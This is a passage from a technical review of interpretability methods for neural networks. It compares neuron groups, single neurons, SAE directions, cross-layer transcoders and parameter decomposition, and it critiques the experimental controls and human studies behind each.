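Removing the circuits did far more damage than removing random neurons, but the selection method almost guaranteed part of this difference. It picks root neurons that are unusually active for the picture, while many random neurons will already be close to zero, so removing them changes little. Random neurons with similar activations would be a fairer control.

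Kwon and colleagues removed as many neurons outside the circuits as the circuits contained, and this did little harm. They conclude that the circuits are complete, but this doesn't follow, because the remaining outside neurons were still in place. A direct test would have kept only the circuits. The results on intelligibility are more convincing, since over 90% of the 33 participants in a study found the connections appropriate.

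### Searching for information about the prediction

Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *NeuCEPT*, select neurons by what their activations reveal about the prediction. In each layer $l$ they would ideally find the set

$$S_l = \arg\max_S\, I\big(Z_l^{S};\, Z_{l+1}^{S_{l+1}}\big)$$

where $Z_l^S$ stands for the activations of set $S$, $I$ is the information that they share with the critical neurons of the next layer, and a limit on complexity keeps the set small. This is too slow to compute, so they look in each layer for the neurons that are informative about the output itself. The procedure has four steps:

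1. Choose a class, some layers and a precision for each layer.
2. Record the neurons' activations on pictures from the class.
3. Make an artificial "knockoff" of each neuron, which has similar correlations with the other neurons but no information of its own about the output.
4. Keep the neurons that predict the output sufficiently better than their knockoffs.

The precision limits the average share of false selections. Vu and colleagues set it at 0.6 for Inception-v3, so up to 20 of 50 selected neurons could be false on average. They used values as low as 0.4 on CIFAR-10, which would allow 30 of 50. The method also assumes that a unique smallest set of neurons contains all the information. Duplicated neurons violate this assumption. With the copied cat neurons, C alone and D alone would serve equally well.

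After selecting neurons, Vu and colleagues cluster the pictures by those neurons' activations to find different ways the network reaches the same answer. In Inception-v3, for example, one neuron separated pictures of a single goldfish from pictures of a shoal. In CheXNet, which detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, 60.6% of positive predictions were correct overall, but only 36.7% in one cluster of 150 pictures. A doctor could treat predictions in that cluster with more suspicion, even without knowing what each neuron represents.

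They also tested the method on a case with a known answer. They trained a small network to recognise the ten digits, then trained it further to say only whether a digit was odd or even. If it still recognised individual digits, the odd and even answers should each have at least five mechanisms, one per digit. Five clusters matched the original digits best. In a larger network that distinguished animals from objects, the best number of clusters was less clear.

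To test the neurons' importance, Vu and colleagues added noise to a layer while protecting the selected neurons. Accuracy usually stayed higher than when they protected neurons chosen by standard attribution methods. Adding noise to the other neurons is a milder test than removing them, and they did not test random groups as a control.

### Grouping by weights alone

All of these methods need pictures, and the groups depend on which pictures one uses. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which a later paper has replaced, avoids this by using only the weights. It treats neurons as points and the absolute weights between them as links. A standard algorithm, spectral clustering, then divides the whole network into $k$ modules with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The user chooses $k$ but not a layer, since each module can span all of them. The quality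 of a division into modules $X_1, \dots, X_k$ is

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

where $W$ is the total weight of the links leaving a module, and $\text{vol}$ adds up the weights of all links at each of its neurons. Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives the average share of a module's link weight that leads outside.

The experiments in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* used small networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, pruned until 10% of the weights remained. For networks trained on pictures of clothing with dropout, the n-cut for four modules averaged 1.73, which means that about 43% of a module's link weight led outside it. Randomly shuffling the weights within each layer raised this share to 50%. All ten of these networks were more modular than all of their 320 shuffled versions, but only one of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10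 without dropout was more modular than all of its shuffled versions. The paper describes the networks as still rather monolithic.

Strong links don't guarantee that a module matters, so the study also tested the effect of removing a module's neurons from a single layer of one clothing network. It compared the damage with that from removing each of 100 random groups of the same size. The part of a module in a layer counted as important if removing it did more damage than removing any of the random groups and lowered accuracy by more than 1 percentage point, and if it made up at least 5% of the layer. Some parts met these conditions, but many did not.

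Comparing a proposed group with 100 random groups is a stronger control than comparing it with one. If the proposed group were no more important than a random one, it would do more damage than all 100 only about once in 101 tries. But researchers would still need pictures to find out what an important module responds to.

### Clusters in language models

Clusters of neurons in language models need the same checks. *NEAT* (2025) scores every MLP neuron for a concept, clusters the scores and switches off the highest-scoring cluster. Each neuron has only one score, so the clustering amounts to dividing a ranking into sections. Two neurons with similar scores can share a cluster even if they respond to different things.

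*ADAG* (2026) automatically describes clusters of neurons, then removes them one at a time. For one prompt, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing a cluster labelled as the first token of capital cities made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Removing one labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. These changes fit the labels well, but most of the other clusters had little effect when removed individually, possibly because of redundancy.

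*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) argues that clustering alone can't show what a group is, because different mechanisms could produce the same clusters. Its method clusters attention heads that are active together, then checks whether removing a cluster does the predicted kind of damage and significantly more of it than removing random heads. Groups in ordinary models passed this test. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, clustering that looked equally careful did not produce a valid group.

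### Which checks have researchers made?

The table compares the main experiments on the five methods for image networks.

| Check | NeurFlow | Relaxed Decision Regions | Granular Concept Circuits | NeuCEPT | Weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the group | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keep only the group | Yes | No | No | Partly, with noise on the rest | No |
| Random groups of equal size | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
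| Other layers | Yes | Yes, by comparing pictures | Circuits span layers | Two layers per network | Yes |
| Unseen inputs | No separate set described | No separate set described | No, same picture | No separate set described | Yes |
| Retrained network | No | No | No | No | Only for the degree of modularity |

Only NeurFlow fully tests both removing the neurons and keeping only them, and it tests all the core neurons as one group. The weight-based method easily passes the check on unseen inputs because it finds its modules without using images and measures the damage on test images. Its evaluation also used ten trained networks per dataset, but it compared how modular the networks were, not whether the same modules appeared again.

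Without tests on retrained networks, the best evidence about stability comes from changing the search on a single network. When Cao and colleagues varied the number of patches per neuron from 30 to 190, at least 14 of the 16 core neurons stayed the same on average. Changing the method had a larger effect. When the methods selected equal numbers of neurons in ResNet-50, NeurFlow shared 72% of its selection with the critical-pathways method of Khakzar and colleagues, but only 49% with NeuCEPT.

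NeuCEPT and NeurFlow can be compared by removing the groups of neurons they find. For the classes "bald eagle" and "great white shark", removing NeuCEPT's groups didn't change the predicted probabilities, while removing NeurFlow's smaller groups changed them substantially. For "bee", both methods found groups whose removal could change the prediction. Three classes are too few to rank the methods.

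## Should explanations use neurons, groups of neurons or directions?

An explanation can use groups of neurons, single neurons, directions in a layer's activation space, or units that span several layers. The main objection to groups is that a list of neurons leaves out their weights. If a network stores many concepts in few neurons, the concepts may differ only in those weights.

### Three concepts in two neurons

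Suppose a layer has only two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and has to represent dogs, cats and cars. It can give each concept its own direction, with 120 degrees between any two:

$$d_{\text{dog}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_{\text{cat}} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_{\text{car}} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

A picture's activations are the sum of the directions for the concepts it contains. A ReLU neuron in the next layer detects a concept by using that concept's direction as its weights.

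| Picture contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Dog score | Cat score | Car score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and cat | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are perfect when one concept is present, half as large when two are, and zero when all three are, so this arrangement works well only if the concepts rarely occur together. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy network, devised by Elhage and colleagues, that learns such arrangements, known as superposition, by itself. The network has to reproduce a list of rarely active features after passing them through a narrower layer, and the features' directions often form a regular polygon.

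Both neurons in the example respond to more than one concept. Cats and cars both use neurons 1 and 2 and differ only in the sign of the second weight, so someone who knew only that "cat" is in neurons 1 and 2 could not tell a cat from a car.

A list of neurons can identify a concept even when concepts share neurons. In the ten-neuron layer where each item has three active neurons, every neuron is active for 36 items, but each of the 120 items has a different list. Lists can't distinguish concepts that use the same neurons with different weights.

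### When the neuron axes are special

Even if any direction can carry a concept, the neuron axes are special because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately. It turns the activations (−1, 1) into (0, 1). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the activations become (0, 1.41), the ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (−1, 1) again. Since rotating the axes changes what the layer computes, a network can benefit from lining its concepts up with the neuron axes.

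In the residual path of a language model, by contrast, one could rotate all the activations, adjust the weights that read from the path and write to it, and get exactly the same outputs. The design therefore doesn't require single channels to stand out there, although they still can, as one did in LLaDA.

Special axes don't guarantee one concept per neuron either. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), a toy network has to compute 100 functions, one for each input feature, with only 50 ReLU neurons. The network uses several neurons for each function, and each neuron helps compute several functions. With only one function per neuron, it could compute just half of them.

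### Can people recognise directions more easily?

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people find directions clearer than neurons. The 2026 revision includes 16,835 responses from 481 people. Each trial showed nine pictures that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that barely activated it. Participants chose which of two new pictures belonged with the strongly activating ones, so guessing would score 50%.

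The experiments covered 80 neurons, spread over many layers, from each of two networks. To find a matching direction for a neuron, Colin and colleagues took the 300 pictures that activated it most and recorded the activations of its whole layer. They approximated these as sums of ten directions with no negative weights, then chose the direction that was most often the strongest. The second and third experiments tried to remove a shortcut by matching the subject matter of the two sets of nine pictures. Otherwise, a participant might see that the contrasting pictures all showed monkeys and pick the new picture without one.

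| Experiment | Network | Single neurons | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Second, subjects matched | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Third, subjects matched | VGG-16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Assuming that participants guessed whenever they did not recognise the pattern, they recognised it in 52% of neuron trials and 70% of direction trials in the second experiment. Directions also became easier to recognise in deeper layers, with correlations between accuracy and depth of 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG-16. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, neither significant after correction for multiple tests.

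An earlier version of the paper, *Local vs distributed representations*, also reported that directions contributed more to the networks' decisions. The revised version finds no significant difference in ResNet-50 and a slight advantage for directions in VGG-16. The main argument for directions from these experiments is therefore how easily people recognise them.

Even the recognition scores are inflated. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced the nine strongly activating pictures with pictures from the middle of a neuron's ranking, which give almost no information about what it detects. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably by ruling out the wrong answer. This should distort comparisons between networks more than comparisons within one network.

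None of these experiments tested small groups of neurons, and the directions were not small groups in disguise. Colin and colleagues measured how concentrated each direction's weights were, on a scale from 0 (equal weights on all neurons) to 1 (a single neuron). A direction with equal weights on $k$ of a layer's $p$ neurons would score

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

The average was 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG-16. In a layer of 512 neurons, 0.40 corresponds to equal weights on about 195 neurons and 0.45 to equal weights on about 166. Real weights are unequal, so a few neurons might still dominate, but directions like these are much more spread out than the set of 20 ski-resort neurons.

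### Sparse autoencoders and their faults

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the usual source of directions in language models, turn a layer's activations $x$ into a longer list of values $f$, called latents, and then try to reconstruct $x$ from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and the matching latent measures how strongly that direction is present. As *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) explains, training balances accurate reconstruction against sparsity. A common way to do this is to minimise

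$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where a larger $\lambda$ keeps more latents at zero. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used SAEs with about 16,000 latents for each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, choosing versions in which roughly 100 were active at a time.

An SAE with three latents could recover the dog, cat and car directions from the two-neuron layer. If its encoder computed the scores in the table, it would perfectly reconstruct the layer's activations for a picture of a dog. For a picture of a dog and a cat, the dog and cat latents would each be 0.5, and the SAE would reconstruct only half of the activations. The missing half is reconstruction error, which no latent explains.

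In large models this error can be serious. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test that replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents. The altered model performed about as well as GPT-4 would have with 10% of its training computation.

The directions also depend on the SAE. A small SAE may have a single latent for dogs, while a larger one splits it into latents for huskies, terriers and so on, which is called feature splitting. In a related problem called absorption, a general latent stops responding to cases that a more specific latent covers, so the "dog" latent might not activate for huskies. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) cites work which found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Directions therefore need the same stability checks as groups of neurons.

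### The same circuits in neurons and directions

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with SAE latents on the same task. Llama-3.1-8B had to give "have" a higher probability than "has" after openings such as "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers ranked units by their estimated effect on the relative probability of the two words and kept the top few as a circuit, a set of connected units that should be enough to produce the behaviour. They fixed the other units at their average values and tested the circuit on new sentences.

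If $m$ is the difference between the two verbs' logits, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{all ablated})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{all ablated})}$$

For example, if the preference for the right verb is 4 in the full model, 3.6 in the circuit and 0 in the fully ablated model, the faithfulness is 0.9. A second score, completeness, uses the same formula with the circuit ablated and everything else intact, and should be close to 0.

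Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's outputs, which go straight onto the residual path. Using the activations inside the MLP instead, right after its nonlinear function, made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the neuron axes are special there.

When units were ranked with integrated gradients, explanations still needed slightly fewer SAE latents than neurons. This gap closed with RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations for each input before estimating effects. With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. This count slightly overstates the number of distinct neurons, because it treats the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units.

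This is good evidence that circuits in language models can look sparse without learned directions. It is weaker evidence that superposition is unimportant, because the task involves only one distinction in four kinds of sentence. In the two-neuron layer, neuron 1 alone could separate dogs from cats in a test without cars, even though it also responds to cars.

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with large estimated effects. The 23 of these that they picked out by hand fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, multiplying the activations by a suitable factor changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital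 to the state for most of 50 questions.

These groups span multiple layers. The "Texas" group has one neuron in layer 6 and one in layer 21, and the six neurons in the "capital" group range from layer 3 to layer 20. Choosing a single key layer would have left out part of each group.

### Features across several layers

Anthropic had traced the same kind of question in 2025 with a cross-layer transcoder, which allows one feature to affect several layers. An ordinary transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, the features $f^{(k)}$ read at layer $k$ can contribute to the predicted output of that MLP and all later ones:

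$$\hat{m}^{(l)} = \sum_{k \le l} W^{k \to l} f^{(k)}$$

Suppose five successive MLPs each strengthen a signal for "capital city". Separate transcoders might find five similar features, while a cross-layer transcoder could describe them all with a single feature. This makes the explanation shorter but no longer shows what each MLP does. The explanation also describes a substitute for the MLPs, so someone who wants to edit the original weights must still find which ones strengthen the signal.

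Another approach divides up the weights themselves. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), introduced by Braun and colleagues, treats all of a network's weights as one long list $\theta$ and looks for components that add up to it:

$$\theta = \sum_c P_c$$

Each component should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them for any given input. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights spread across many neurons and layers. One component could contain all of those weights, and removing it should affect the output only when the network uses that fact.

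Each APD component is as large as the whole network, so storing thousands of them is impractical. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, saves memory by dividing each weight matrix into simpler parts that read one direction and write one direction:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

A small network predicts each part's importance $g_c$, from 0 to 1, for the current input. Training multiplies each part by a random number between $g_c$ and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. The lower a part's importance, the more training can shrink it, from not at all at 1 to complete removal at 0.

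This largely avoids feature splitting, because the parts have to add up to the original weights. In one toy network, SPD could use up to 20 parts for a two-dimensional matrix that copied its input, but it used only two. In another, 50 neurons across two layers computed 100 functions. SPD found parts for each function in both layers, so an explanation of either layer alone would have missed some of every function.

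The researchers could match these parts across layers because they already knew the functions. In an ordinary network, they would have to cluster the parts, which brings back the problem of deciding what belongs together. Even in a toy network, APD divided one matrix into 100 components, while SPD treated it as a single large component. Bushnaq and colleagues consider SPD's result more accurate.

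A 2026 successor, VPD, searches for the most damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant parts instead of relying only on random ones. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The model used an average of 205 parts per token, about 2% of those in use overall. The first layer used 45, the second 19, the third 50 and the last 92, or about 45% of the total.

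Keeping only the parts judged important raised the model's perplexity from about 15 to 19. More worryingly, a 160-step search found combinations of "unimportant" parts whose removal changed the predictions drastically, although removing the combinations found in 20 steps did much less damage. VPD reconstructed the model better than transcoders with the same number of active units, but this advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained on the same objective.

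A key layer can be useful to study even when a mechanism spans several layers. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 was a good place to find neurons for ski resorts, even though earlier layers must have helped to detect the snow and mountains. Explaining how the network reached a result requires studying several layers, though one may be enough to read the result itself.

### Prediction, editing and understanding

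Neurons are part of the original network, so using them to predict what it will do has the advantage of leaving no reconstruction error. On verb agreement, a small group of neurons was as useful as SAE latents. Nobody has shown that this holds for most behaviours, and a short list of neurons chosen on one kind of text may omit neurons that matter for other kinds.

Superposition causes the most trouble for neurons when someone tries to edit the network. If they try to remove "cat" from the two-neuron layer by setting neuron 2 to zero, cats and cars produce identical activations, (−0.5, 0), so the edit damages "car" as badly as "cat". Removing everything along the cat direction works better, because the cat score falls to zero while the dog and car scores fall only from 1 to 0.75. With an SAE, they could subtract the cat direction only when the "cat" latent was active, leaving the activations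 for dogs and cars unchanged.

That edit changes activations, so it has to run every time someone uses the network. In principle, parameter decomposition is better suited to permanent changes. Bushnaq and colleagues used it to rewrite by hand the part of their small model involved in predicting emotions, but they present this as a proof of concept.

For human understanding, directions have better experimental support than single neurons. But people can think they understand a direction when they don't. In a 2026 study, Colin and colleagues asked some people to click where an SAE feature was active in a new picture, and others to describe features in words. Of the six vision transformers tested, DINOv2 had the most confident descriptions but the lowest click score, 71, where chance is 50. The best model scored 86.

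Groups might be easier to understand than single neurons or directions if each group has a clear label, but harder if explaining one answer takes 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues say that such circuits still have too many neurons for people to interpret easily. The existing experiments can't settle this. Those that compared neurons with directions on the same circuits didn't ask people to use the explanations, and those that did left out groups. A fair test would give people equally long explanations of the same behaviour in terms of neurons, groups or directions, and ask them to predict the network's answers to new inputs and the effects of specific edits.
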